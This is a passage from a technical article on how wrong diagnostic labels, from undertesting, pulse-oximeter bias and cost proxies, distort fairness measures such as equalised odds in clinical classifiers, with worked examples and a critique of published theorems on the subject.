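Disparate censorship can occur without undertesting, for example when one group is younger and needs fewer tests. Undertesting can occur even when overall testing rates are equal, if one group is sicker and should have had more tests. Among untested patients, only those who are ill get a wrong label. If the test is perfectly accurate, the false-record rate is 0 and a group's missed-case rate is the share of its ill patients who were not tested.

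This label noise is feature-dependent because clinicians use symptoms and history to decide whom to test. In the simplest model of Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, clinicians test nearly everyone above some level of risk and few patients below it. If that level is higher for one group, the extra cases missed in that group are those that looked least severe.

The same authors simulated two groups, trained models on the recorded labels and tested them against the true ones. When clinicians undertested the higher-risk group, the model's ranking accuracy for that group fell relative to the other group. When they undertested the lower-risk group, the difference in ranking accuracy stayed within 0.01, even as the missed-case rate in that group approached 100%. This was partly because the lower-risk group had few cases to miss. The result concerns only how well a model orders patients by risk, so TPRs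 and FPRs at a fixed threshold could still differ between the groups.

**Evidence from emergency departments.** Chang, Sjoding and Wiens also compared testing rates in MIMIC-IV, a public dataset from a Boston teaching hospital that is widely used to train clinical models. Across 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients, Black patients were less likely to get blood counts, metabolic panels, blood cultures and chest X-rays, among other tests. The comparison did not adjust for how ill the patients were, so it shows disparate censorship but cannot establish whether Black patients were undertested.

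In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) came closer to comparing patients at equal risk. For emergency visits at the Boston hospital and the University of Michigan, they paired Black patients with White patients of the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency). They could match about half of Black patients' visits in Boston and 69% in Michigan. The table gives the White testing rate minus the Black testing rate, in percentage points, for the matched visits.

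| Test | Boston | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Blood culture | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Troponin (heart damage) | −2.1 | −2.2 |

Before matching, the gap for blood counts in Boston was 9.1 points, so most of it came from differences in the matched characteristics. The median age there was 55 for White patients and 46 for Black patients. The university's press release, Smith's *Accounting for bias in medical data helps prevent AI from amplifying racial disparity* (2024), reports testing rates "up to 4.5% higher" for comparable White patients. That is more than twice the largest gap in the article's main matched analysis, and an auditor should rely on the article.

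Gaps this small can still matter, depending on which patients go without the test. Suppose that 3% of visits involve sepsis and that the share of visits with a culture order is 0.9 percentage points lower for Black patients. If all the missing cultures would have been for patients with sepsis, a label that requires a culture would miss 30% of Black patients' sepsis cases. The labels would be no worse if none of those patients had sepsis. The testing rates are compatible with either, and Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues say they could not tell whether White patients got too many tests or Black patients too few.

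The direction of the gap also varies. Black patients got more troponin tests, so a label based on troponin might miss fewer of their cases. Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, studied 15,601 intensive care patients with sepsis in MIMIC-IV. After they adjusted for severity and other differences, the odds that a Black patient had a lactate test on the first day were 1.19 times those of a White patient. These patients all met the Sepsis-3 definition, so the study could not include patients whose sepsis went unrecorded because clinicians never suspected an infection. An auditor has to check the particular test behind a label, in patients selected before anyone decided whether to order it.

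### Pulse oximeters

Testing everyone does not help if the test is less accurate for one group. A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen. The reference method measures saturation directly in blood drawn from an artery. Oximeters tend to read too high in people with darker skin, so they can miss low blood oxygen (hypoxaemia).

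Several US studies have compared the two methods in patients who had both measurements within minutes of each other. The table shows how often arterial saturation was below 88% despite a higher oximeter reading.

| Setting | Oximeter reading | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 92–96% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| Intensive care in 178 hospitals, 2014–15 | 92–96% | 17.0% | 6.2% |
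| Five databases, mostly intensive care | 88% or more | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| Veterans' hospitals, general wards, 2013–19 | 92% or more | 19.6% | 15.6% |

The first two rows are the original figures that raised concern about the devices, with a rate almost three times as high in Black patients. The third row comes from *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021), which covered 87,971 patient encounters. The fourth comes from *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues, 2022), which covered 30,039 pairs of readings. In these later cohorts the rate was only 1.4 and 1.3 times as high in Black patients, though the studies covered different ranges of readings and different kinds of patients. The gap on the veterans' wards was still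 4.0 points after adjustment for age, sex and diagnoses. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports a similar pattern, with rates of 9.6% for Black children and 5.8% for White children.

These percentages are calculated among patients with a reassuring oximeter reading, whereas a missed-case rate is calculated among patients whose blood oxygen is truly low. They also cover only patients whose doctors ordered an arterial test, which happened in 5.6% of White patients' encounters and 2.8% of Black patients' encounters in the five databases. The reference measurement itself may therefore be subject to undertesting.

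*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these problems. The researchers took 11,018 paired readings from 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units, where staff routinely draw arterial blood, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of inferring it from race. They tested five oximeter models that England's National Health Service had given Covid patients to use at home. At the same arterial saturation, the oximeters read only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin.

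That small shift has a large effect once a threshold turns readings into labels. Suppose a dataset records hypoxaemia when the oximeter reads 94% or less, and true hypoxaemia is an arterial saturation of 92% or less. For the worst of the five devices, the missed-case rate would be 62.2% for dark skin and 26.9% for light skin. Across the devices, the gap would range from 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points. The false-record rate would be lower for darker skin, because a device that reads too high gives fewer false alarms. Both differences reduce the recorded prevalence of hypoxaemia in patients with darker skin.

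Oximeter noise is also feature-dependent. All five devices read too high when saturation was low and too low when it was high, and the size of the error differed between devices. A hospital that changes its oximeters may therefore change its label noise. Skin tone also varies within every racial group, so a single missed-case rate for Black patients would average over people for whom the oximeter works quite differently.

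Oximeter errors make labels wrong only if the readings help to define the labels. If a classifier predicts death from features that include the oximeter reading, the labels are unaffected. The classifier may underestimate the risk of Black patients because their oxygen looks better than it is, but comparing TPRs based on recorded deaths can reveal this. If the classifier instead predicts hypoxaemia, and the dataset defines hypoxaemia by the oximeter, a case that both the oximeter and the classifier miss is counted as a correct prediction. A sepsis definition that used oximeter readings to score lung function would be partly affected in the same way. Before concluding that a known device error has made the labels wrong, an auditor should check whether the rule that assigns them uses the device's reading.

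### Costs in place of illness

Sometimes the recorded value is accurate but measures something other than what the classifier is meant to predict. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm widely used by US health systems to choose patients for programmes that give extra help with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health care costs as a stand-in for need.

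Costs depend on how ill patients are and whether they get care. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. At a given risk score, Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a label that combined costs with health.

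In the notation used for diagnoses, Y=1 would mean high health needs and Ỹ=1 would mean high costs. The missed cases are patients with high needs but low costs, and they are more common among Black patients. This label noise is probably feature-dependent, because the difference between need and spending should vary with a patient's illness and insurance. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an audit using costs as labels would have found little wrong.

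Checking the model against costs alone could even have made matters worse. Mhasawade and colleagues re-analysed 48,784 patient-years from a synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained a model to predict costs without race as an input. At the same score, White patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions, so judged by costs alone, the model seemed to score Black patients too high. When they added race as an input, costs at the same score became about equal, but the gap in chronic conditions grew. A developer who saw only the cost data would have considered this an improvement.

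### Four checks and their assumptions

Each of the following checks brings in information that the label column lacks, or tries to do without it.

| Check | Sign of worse labels in a group | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Compare testing rates at equal risk | Fewer tests for patients who look the same | Patients who look the same have the same risk |
| Have experts relabel a sample | More corrections in that group | The experts have enough information to find missed cases |
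| Compare with a second outcome | Same recorded risk, but worse second outcome | The second outcome reflects illness equally well in every group |
| Learnability diagnostic | Patients with the same label are harder to model in one group | Such a difference comes from the label |

**Testing rates at equal risk.** When a label depends on someone ordering a test, the auditor can match or group patients by what staff knew before that decision, as Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues did, and compare the share of each racial group that was tested. The matching variables can be biased. A nurse may give a Black patient a less urgent triage score for the same problem, and matching on the score would then hide part of the undertesting. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis without the score and got similar results. Differences in illness that the variables don't capture are harder to account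 for. If Black patients tend to come to hospital later in an illness, they could still be undertested even when they are tested as often as other patients with the same complaint.

If clinicians test a group less often and a larger share of its tests come back positive, they may be waiting for a higher risk before testing that group. But the share of positive tests can also differ when doctors apply the same rule to everyone. Suppose they test every patient with a risk above 10%. If most tested patients have a risk of about 15% in one group and 40% in the other, the second group will have a much larger share of positive tests. Statistical methods called threshold tests try to avoid this problem by modelling how risk is distributed in each group and estimating the risk level at which doctors order the test.

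Chang, Sjoding and Wiens recommend threshold tests for detecting undertesting when the same features imply the same risk in every group. They consider detection an unsolved problem when the same features imply different risks, for instance because a disease has different symptoms in different groups.

Experts can relabel a sample of patient records, which can reveal errors from any cause if the records contain the evidence. The sample must include both recorded cases and recorded non-cases from every group, because missed cases are found only among the non-cases. The experts should not see the recorded label or, where possible, the patient's race.

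Missed cases are usually rare among recorded non-cases, so small random samples are of little use. In the earlier made-up example, with missed-case rates of 10% in group A and 40% in group B, group A had 50 missed cases among 9,455 recorded non-cases and group B had 200 among 9,605. If experts reviewed 500 random recorded non-cases from each group, they would find about 3 missed cases in A and 10 in B, which is barely enough to distinguish the groups. An auditor can find more by oversampling patients who seem likely to be ill, as long as the auditor weights them back to their true share before estimating error rates.

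Experts who review a chart cannot find a disease that nobody looked for, and they may trust an oximeter reading that was too high. Their review may therefore show equally few errors in both groups even though one group was undertested. They can more reliably correct labels that software extracted from radiology reports, because they can look at the X-ray again. The most reliable check is to give the reference test to a random sample of every group, regardless of whether the patients' doctors would have ordered it. This may be hard to justify for invasive tests such as drawing arterial blood.

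Data on chronic conditions revealed the fault in the cost label. An auditor can use the same approach with any second measure of the illness. The auditor groups patients into ranges by their predicted chance of a recorded diagnosis, then compares the second measure between racial groups within each range. For postpartum depression, the second measure could be answers to a screening questionnaire.

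The second outcome should come from a different process than the first. The three sepsis definitions do not meet this requirement, because all three draw on the same records of care. Later deaths depend less on decisions to order tests, though they also reflect how well a hospital treated each group. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed ones. In the cost example, missed diagnoses would probably make Black patients look healthier than they were, so the true gap may have been larger than the measured one.

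Finding a gap in the second outcome is more informative than finding none. Mhasawade and colleagues simulated 10,000 people, with one biased proxy and two unbiased ones. A model trained on the biased proxy looked fair when they checked it against that proxy and unfair against either of the others. The gap was smaller for the noisier unbiased proxy. A very noisy second outcome could therefore hide a real problem, even if its errors are the same in every group.

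**Learnability.** Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues propose a check that needs neither experts nor a trusted outcome in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025). Their method, AEquity, uses an autoencoder, which is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct data. They train it on increasingly large samples of patients from one racial group who share a label, and record how the reconstruction error falls. They use the curvature of the resulting error curve to calculate a score, on a logarithmic scale, for how many patients the network needs. If the score differs between Black and White patients with the same label, the label may apply to different kinds of patients in the two groups.

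They tried this on the cost data with a sample of 1,024 patients, half of them Black. Among patients labelled high-risk by total costs, the scores of Black and White patients differed by 0.47 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.52), which corresponds to a factor of about 1.4 in the number of patients needed. When they used the number of active chronic conditions as the label instead, there was no clear difference (95% interval −0.04 to 0.16). This agrees with what Obermeyer and colleagues found by other means. Among low-risk patients, however, differences remained with every label but were smallest with chronic conditions.

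AEquity measures how alike the patients with a given label are, not whether the label is right. One group's patients may be more varied for real medical reasons. If a label misses cases at random in one group, the recorded cases would be fewer but otherwise similar, and the scores might hardly differ. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot pinpoint the cause of a difference.

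In the AEquity researchers' own results on a national health survey, the scores of Black and White participants differed by 1.00 for death within one year, twice as much as for total costs, and by 0.60 for death within five years. The researchers treated this as label bias and preferred the five-year outcome. But deaths are among the most reliably recorded outcomes in medicine, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain such a large difference. AEquity may help a developer choose between candidate labels, but an auditor who wants to know whether one group's diagnoses are less accurate still needs tests, expert review or a second outcome.

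## How label noise changes each measure

Wrong labels in the test data change which predictions an auditor counts as errors, while wrong labels in the training data change the classifier. To separate these effects, we first assume that the classifier is already trained and only the test labels can be wrong.

### The mixing formulas

The demographic parity difference does not depend on the diagnoses in the test set, so replacing them all with random ones would not change it. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026), which is about combining labels from several unreliable annotators, uses demographic parity for this reason.

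The equalised odds difference does depend on the test labels. Take one racial group, and let q be the share of its recorded cases who are truly ill, P(Y=1 | Ỹ=1). The recorded TPR is the share of recorded cases that the classifier flags, and these recorded cases are a mixture of ill patients and healthy patients with a false record. Under class-conditional noise, the errors in the records have nothing to do with the patients' features, and the classifier sees only the features. It therefore flags the ill patients in this mixture at the true TPR and the healthy ones at the true FPR:

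recorded TPR = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR

Now let u be the share of recorded non-cases who are truly ill, P(Y=1 | Ỹ=0). The same reasoning gives

recorded FPR = u × TPR + (1 − u) × FPR

*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) gives equivalent formulas. Its application is a detector that has to distinguish neutrons from gamma rays, and nobody can produce a pure sample of either.

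The shares q and u are not the same as the noise rates. If π is the group's prevalence, m its missed-case rate and f its false-record rate, Bayes' rule gives

q = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

u = πm / [πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) derives the same conversion. The conversion matters in practice because m and u can differ widely. If prevalence is 20% and the records miss 40% of cases but list no false cases, only 9% of the recorded non-cases are ill.

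If the classifier is better than chance, both recorded rates lie between the true FPR and the true TPR. Subtracting one formula from the other shows how much closer together they are:

recorded TPR − recorded FPR = (q − u) × (TPR − FPR)

Menon and colleagues show that label noise shrinks the distance between 0.5 and the chance of scoring a random case above a random non-case by the same factor, q − u. With the 9% above, q − u is 0.91, and a model whose true chance is 0.89 would appear to have 0.85. If the labels are less accurate for one racial group, a classifier that works equally well for everyone will look worse for that group.

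### Cases missed at random

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill. A classifier has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 in both groups, so it flags 160 ill and 80 healthy patients in each. The demographic parity difference and the true equalised odds difference are both 0.

All of group A's labels are correct. In group B, the dataset records a random 80 of the 200 cases (40%) as healthy. The classifier flags 96 of the 120 recorded cases, so the recorded TPR is still 0.80. The dataset records no healthy patients as cases, so q is 1, and the 120 recorded cases are a random sample of all 200 and have the same TPR.

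Label errors raise group B's recorded false positive rate (FPR). The group's 880 recorded non-cases include 800 healthy patients and 80 cases mislabelled as non-cases. The classifier flags 80 of the healthy patients and 64 of the mislabelled cases, so the recorded FPR is 144/880 = 0.164, compared with 0.10 in group A. The recorded equalised odds difference is therefore 0.064, although the classifier's true error rates are the same in both groups.

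Of the 144 apparent false alarms in group B, 64 are ill patients whom the doctors missed and the classifier found. An auditor relying on the doctors' labels would count these as errors and conclude that the classifier gives too many false alarms for this group. A significance test would not reveal the mistake, because the gap of 0.064 is larger than its 95% margin of error of about 0.03. Adding patients would reduce the margin without changing the gap.

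False records of illness have the opposite effect. Suppose the dataset contains all 200 of group B's cases but records 80 of its 800 healthy patients as ill, again at random. The recorded FPR is still 0.10, but the classifier flags only 8 of the 80 mislabelled patients, so the recorded TPR falls to 168/280 = 0.60. The false gap is 0.20, three times as large as before, because cases are the smaller class and the same number of errors makes up a larger share of them.

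For a rare condition, a few false records can matter more than many missed cases. In the earlier made-up example, both groups had a prevalence of 5% and a false-record rate of 1%, but the missed-case rate was 10% in group A and 40% in group B. If a classifier had a true TPR of 0.80 and a true FPR of 0.10 in both groups, the recorded FPRs would differ by 0.011. The recorded TPRs would be 0.68 in group A and 0.63 in group B, a gap of 0.046 before rounding, because false records make up 17% of recorded cases in group A and 24% in group B.

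### When the missed cases are harder to detect

Doctors rarely miss cases at random. When patients are undertested, for instance, doctors mostly miss milder cases, which a classifier is also likely to overlook. Suppose the classifier flags 32 of the 80 cases doctors missed instead of 64, with everything else as before.

| Group B | Missed at random | Harder cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among the 120 recorded cases | 96 | 96 |
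| Flags among the 80 missed cases | 64 | 32 |
| Flags among the 800 healthy patients | 80 | 80 |
| Recorded TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True TPR | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Recorded FPR | 0.164 | 0.127 |
| True FPR | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Recorded equalised odds difference from A | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| True equalised odds difference from A | 0 | 0.16 |
| Demographic parity difference from A | 0 | 0.032 |

The recorded difference is smaller in the right-hand column, where the classifier is worse for group B. The recorded gap there is also in false alarms, although the true gap is in missed cases. With 1,000 patients per group, neither the recorded equalised odds difference of 0.027 nor the demographic parity difference of 0.032 would be statistically significant. The auditor would probably report that the classifier treats the groups alike, even though it misses 36% of the cases in group B and 20% in group A.

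The mixing formulas fail in this example because they assume that the classifier flags missed cases as often as recorded ones. Without that assumption, and as long as there are no false records,

true TPR = (1 − m) × recorded TPR + m × flag rate among missed cases

For group B, the true TPR is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.64. The auditor knows the recorded TPR and may have an estimate of m. The flag rate among missed cases is harder to estimate, because nobody knows which patients were missed.

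*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) studies the same problem in criminal justice, where developers train and test risk scores on arrests because they cannot observe offences. The missed cases there are people who reoffended without being caught. Fogliato and colleagues show that the recorded TPR is too high exactly when missed cases have lower odds of being flagged than recorded ones. In the example, the odds are 32 to 48 for missed cases and 96 to 24 for recorded ones. The researchers consider it unlikely that missed cases would be easier to flag in practice.

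That seems right for undertesting but is less clear when an illness goes unrecorded for administrative reasons, such as when a hospital transfers its sickest patients before anyone enters a diagnosis. If the classifier flagged 72 of the 80 missed cases, the true TPR would be 0.84, higher than the recorded one.

The recorded FPR is too high whenever the classifier flags missed cases more often than recorded non-cases overall. Even the harder cases in the table meet this condition, since the classifier flags 40% of them and 12.7% of recorded non-cases. Fogliato and colleagues also prove that if the recorded TPR exceeds the recorded FPR, missed cases cannot make both rates look too low. That would require the classifier to flag missed cases more often than recorded cases but less often than recorded non-cases.

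### Equal noise rates and unequal prevalence

Label errors that occur at the same rates in both groups do not cancel out if prevalence differs, because q and u depend on prevalence. Suppose that, in both groups, 10% of true cases are recorded as healthy and 10% of healthy patients are recorded as ill. Prevalence is 50% in one group and 10% in the other, and the classifier again has a true TPR of 0.80 and a true FPR of 0.10 in both.

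| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recorded cases who are ill (q) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Share of recorded non-cases who are ill (u) | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| Recorded TPR | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Recorded FPR | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The equalised odds difference is 0.28 with the recorded labels and 0 with the true labels. In the lower-prevalence group, healthy patients outnumber ill ones by nine to one, so wrongly labelling 10% of healthy patients as ill produces as many false cases as correctly recorded ones.

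Much smaller error rates can also create a false gap in TPR. In the cardiac amyloidosis study by Hourmozdi and colleagues, prevalence was 20% among Black patients and 4% among White patients. If 1% of healthy patients in each group had a false diagnosis, a classifier with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 in both groups would have recorded TPRs of 0.77 for Black patients and 0.66 for White patients. This false gap of 0.11 would make the classifier look better for Black patients and could hide a real disadvantage of the same size for them. The study used confirmed cases, but a hospital that took its labels from billing codes could easily record a false diagnosis for 1% of healthy patients.

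Experiments with real datasets also show that equal noise can affect groups unequally. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) kept each model fixed and flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random, regardless of group. Calibration error, their main measure, changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group than in the largest in every dataset. They found a similar pattern for other measures, including error rates.

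Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to group size, since a few flipped labels can have a large effect in a small group. This may explain part of the result, because results for small groups vary more by chance. But the mixing formulas do not include the number of patients, so the average effect of random flips on TPR and FPR does not depend on group size. It does depend on the group's prevalence, so an auditor should compare prevalences before attributing a gap to the size of a minority group.

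### Wrong labels in the training data

Now suppose that the labels were already wrong when the developers trained the classifier. A model that fits its training data well learns the chance that a patient has a recorded diagnosis. Menon and colleagues give the relation between this learned score and the patient's true risk under class-conditional noise:

learned score = (1 − m − f) × true risk + f

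If the records miss 40% of group B's cases at random and contain no false cases, the learned score for a patient in group B is 0.6 times the true risk. This holds if the model can tell the groups apart, with or without race as an input. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags patients in group A if their true risk is at least 0.5, but patients in group B only if theirs is at least 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. No patient in group B can score above 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag none of them.

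Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, prove a similar result for a firm that accepts or rejects applicants. If past decision makers overlooked some qualified applicants in one group, the firm's best threshold rises for that group and stays the same for the other. They tested this on credit scores by lowering the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers. Even with fairly little bias, a lender that followed the biased data without a fairness rule would have stopped lending to Black borrowers altogether.

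The higher threshold can cause many missed diagnoses. Suppose a model uses one normally distributed measurement, with a mean of 0 in healthy patients, a mean of 2 in ill patients and a standard deviation of 1 in both. Prevalence is 20% in both racial groups. Flagging patients whose true risk is at least 0.5 gives a TPR of 0.62. Raising the required risk to 0.83 lowers the TPR to 0.31, so the classifier would find half as large a share of cases in group B as in group A.

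An audit would detect this even if the test labels had the same kind of errors. Because the records miss group B's cases at random, the recorded TPR equals the true TPR, and the recorded equalised odds difference is 0.31. The selection rates are 0.16 and 0.07, so the demographic parity difference is 0.09. Calculating the demographic parity difference requires no test labels, but errors in the training labels can still change it by changing whom the classifier flags.

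If the model cannot tell the groups apart, it learns an average of their labels. In the same example, with groups of equal size, the records miss 20% of all cases. The learned score is therefore 0.8 times the true risk for everyone, and a patient needs a true risk of 0.625 to reach the threshold of 0.5. The TPR is 0.52 in both groups. Neither measure shows a gap, but the label errors in group B cause the classifier to miss more cases in both groups.

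Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, ran this kind of experiment on seven datasets. They randomly selected a share of one group's positive training labels, changed them to negative, and tested the resulting models against the original labels. They also trained a second model to predict each person's group from the other features. Its accuracy is the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. The table gives some of the resulting TPR gaps.

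| Task and groups | Accuracy in guessing the group | No labels changed | 20% changed | 100% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin conditions, light and dark skin | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Reoffending, White and Black defendants | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, White people and others | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The TPR gap grew most in datasets whose features revealed the group. In the employment data, the TPR fell in both groups as the researchers changed more labels, which happens when a model cannot distinguish the groups and averages over them. The datasets also differ in many other ways, so comparing them gives weak evidence. Ceccon and colleagues therefore also removed the features most closely related to the group, one at a time. The same label errors had less effect on the TPR gap as the group became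 harder to guess.

Ceccon and colleagues also left the disadvantaged group out of the training data. For the chest X-rays, this raised the TPR gap from 0.01 to 0.06, a smaller increase than changing 20% of the group's positive labels caused. Adding patients from an underrepresented group may therefore do little good if that group's diagnoses are unreliable.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports a similar experiment with medical images, in which the researchers mislabelled 25% of one group's positive training images. Where the images contained little information about group membership, the models mostly recovered by learning from the other group's correct labels. Where the groups were easy to tell apart, accuracy fell for the mislabelled group and the other group was mostly unharmed. This may often happen with race, because models can recognise it in chest X-rays.

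### A model that copies the errors

Random label errors lower a model's scores, but the model cannot learn which patients have the wrong label. It can learn errors that depend on the features. For example, if 80 of group B's 200 cases are mild and the dataset always records those 80 as healthy, while recording every case in group A correctly, a flexible model that can recognise both the group and the mild cases will learn to flag mild cases in A but not in B. We can compare such a model, assuming it predicts every recorded label correctly, with one that finds every true case.

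| | Copies the records | Finds every case |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged in A | 200 | 200 |
| Patients flagged in B | 120 | 200 |
| True TPR in B | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Recorded TPR in B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recorded FPR in B | 0 | 80/880 = 0.091 |
| Recorded equalised odds difference | 0 | 0.091 |
| True equalised odds difference | 0.40 | 0 |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.08 | 0 |

When scored against the records, the model that misses 40% of group B's cases appears perfect, while the model that misses none appears to give false alarms. A developer who chose between them using the equalised odds difference calculated from the records would choose the worse model.

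Checking calibration would not reveal the problem either. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates increasingly biased labels for one group. As the bias grew, the model's scores for that group continued to agree with the biased labels but agreed less and less with the true ones.

Of the measures in the table, only the demographic parity difference reveals a problem. The copying model flags 20% of group A and 12% of group B, a difference of 0.08. If the auditor knows that the illness is equally common in both groups, this shows that the model is finding a smaller share of group B's cases or giving more false alarms in group A. Without that knowledge, the difference could reflect a lower rate of illness in group B. If group B really had only 120 cases, its labels would be correct and the copying model would produce the same selection rates without making any mistakes.

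### Lemma 1 and Theorems 2 and 3 of Wang, Liu and Levy

Wang and colleagues address a question that matters to anyone who has just run a successful audit: if a classifier satisfies equalised odds on the recorded labels, how far can it be from satisfying it on the true ones? Their answer starts from Lemma 1, which gives each group's true rates in terms of its recorded rates and noise rates:

TPR = (1 − m) × recorded TPR + m × recorded FPR

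FPR = f × recorded TPR + (1 − f) × recorded FPR

The equations in Lemma 1 look like the mixing formulas, but they give the true rates as averages of the recorded rates, rather than the reverse. The weights are the noise rates instead of q and u. Wang and colleagues present the lemma as an extension of a proposition by Menon and colleagues, but that proposition is equivalent to the mixing formulas.

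In the running example with cases missed at random, group B has a missed-case rate of 0.4, a recorded TPR of 0.80 and a recorded FPR of 0.164. Lemma 1 puts the true TPR at 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.164 = 0.545, but the actual value is 0.80. It puts the true FPR at 0.164, the same as the recorded value, but the actual value is 0.10.

The discrepancy arises because Wang and colleagues' proof assumes that once a patient's recorded label is known, the true label has no further bearing on the prediction. They justify this on the grounds that the classifier was trained only on recorded labels. But it classifies new patients using features such as fever and blood pressure, which depend on whether the patient is ill. The assumption requires the classifier to flag ill and healthy patients at the same rate among group B's 880 recorded non-cases, but it flags 80% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy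 ones.

This conflicts with the class-conditional noise model that Wang and colleagues assume in the same paper. Under that model, the classifier flags missed cases at the true TPR and correctly recorded healthy patients at the true FPR. If both assumptions hold and the records miss any cases, the TPR must equal the FPR, so the classifier does no better than chance.

A numerical example in the introduction to Wang and colleagues' paper also contradicts Lemma 1. In one group, a quarter of the labels are wrong, the recorded TPR is 1/2 and the recorded FPR is 1/6. Lemma 1 gives a true TPR of 0.42 for this group, but Wang and colleagues count 200 correct predictions among 300 true cases, which is a true TPR of 0.67.

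Under **Theorem 2**, if groups have equal noise rates and a classifier satisfies equalised odds on the recorded labels, the true TPRs are equal too. This follows from Lemma 1, but under class-conditional noise it holds in general only if the groups also have the same prevalence. In the groups with prevalences of 50% and 10% and an error rate of 10% each way, a classifier could have true TPRs of 0.49 and 0.80 and true FPRs of 0.07 and 0.10, respectively. Its recorded TPR would be 0.45 and its recorded FPR 0.11 in both groups, so it would pass the audit despite a true TPR gap of 0.31.

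**Theorem 3** covers groups with different noise rates. If a classifier satisfies equalised odds on the recorded labels, the theorem gives the true gaps between groups A and B as

TPR gap = |recorded TPR − recorded FPR| × |m_A − m_B|

FPR gap = |recorded TPR − recorded FPR| × |f_A − f_B|

Wang and colleagues conclude that true unfairness is proportional to the difference in noise rates and grows as the classifier becomes more accurate on the recorded labels.

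The running example can also test this if group A stays the same and the classifier flags 160 of the 200 cases in group B but only 24 of the 800 healthy patients. If the labels miss 80 of the cases at random, the recorded TPR in B is 96/120 = 0.80 and the recorded FPR is (64 + 24)/880 = 0.10, the same as in A. The classifier therefore satisfies equalised odds on the recorded labels. Theorem 3 gives a TPR gap of 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 and no FPR gap. The true TPR gap is 0 and the true FPR gap is 0.07, so the theorem is wrong about both the size of the gap and the kind of error.

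Liao and Naghizadeh's results agree with this count. They prove that when past decision makers overlooked a fixed share of one group's qualified members at random, a rule that equalises TPRs on the biased data also equalises the true TPRs, but a rule that equalises FPRs on that data does not equalise the true FPRs. In their credit data, the true FPR gap under the FPR rule rose from below 0.01 to about 0.04 as they increased the bias. If the errors are instead unqualified members of the advantaged group recorded as qualified, FPRs stay equal but TPRs generally do not.

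Lemma 1 does hold for a classifier that reproduces the recorded labels, errors included. The copying model in the previous example has a recorded TPR of 1 and a recorded FPR of 0 in both groups, and a missed-case rate of 0.4 in group B. Lemma 1 correctly gives a true TPR of 0.60, and Theorem 3 a TPR gap of 0.40. The assumption also holds if an auditor mistakenly tests a model on training data whose labels it has memorised. Wang and colleagues' general warning is still correct, since their introductory example shows by direct counting that a classifier can have equal TPRs on the recorded labels and unequal true ones. Their methods for training fair classifiers on noisy labels also use Lemma 1, and the same assumption applies there.

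When there are no false records, the two assumptions differ only in how often the classifier flags missed cases. Under class-conditional noise, it flags them as often as it flags recorded cases. Under Lemma 1, it flags them only as often as it flags other recorded non-cases. In the example with harder missed cases, these assumptions give estimates of 0.80 and 0.53 for group B's true TPR. The actual value is 0.64 because the classifier flags 40% of the missed cases, which cannot be determined from the recorded labels.

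## Bounding and correcting the measures when true labels are missing

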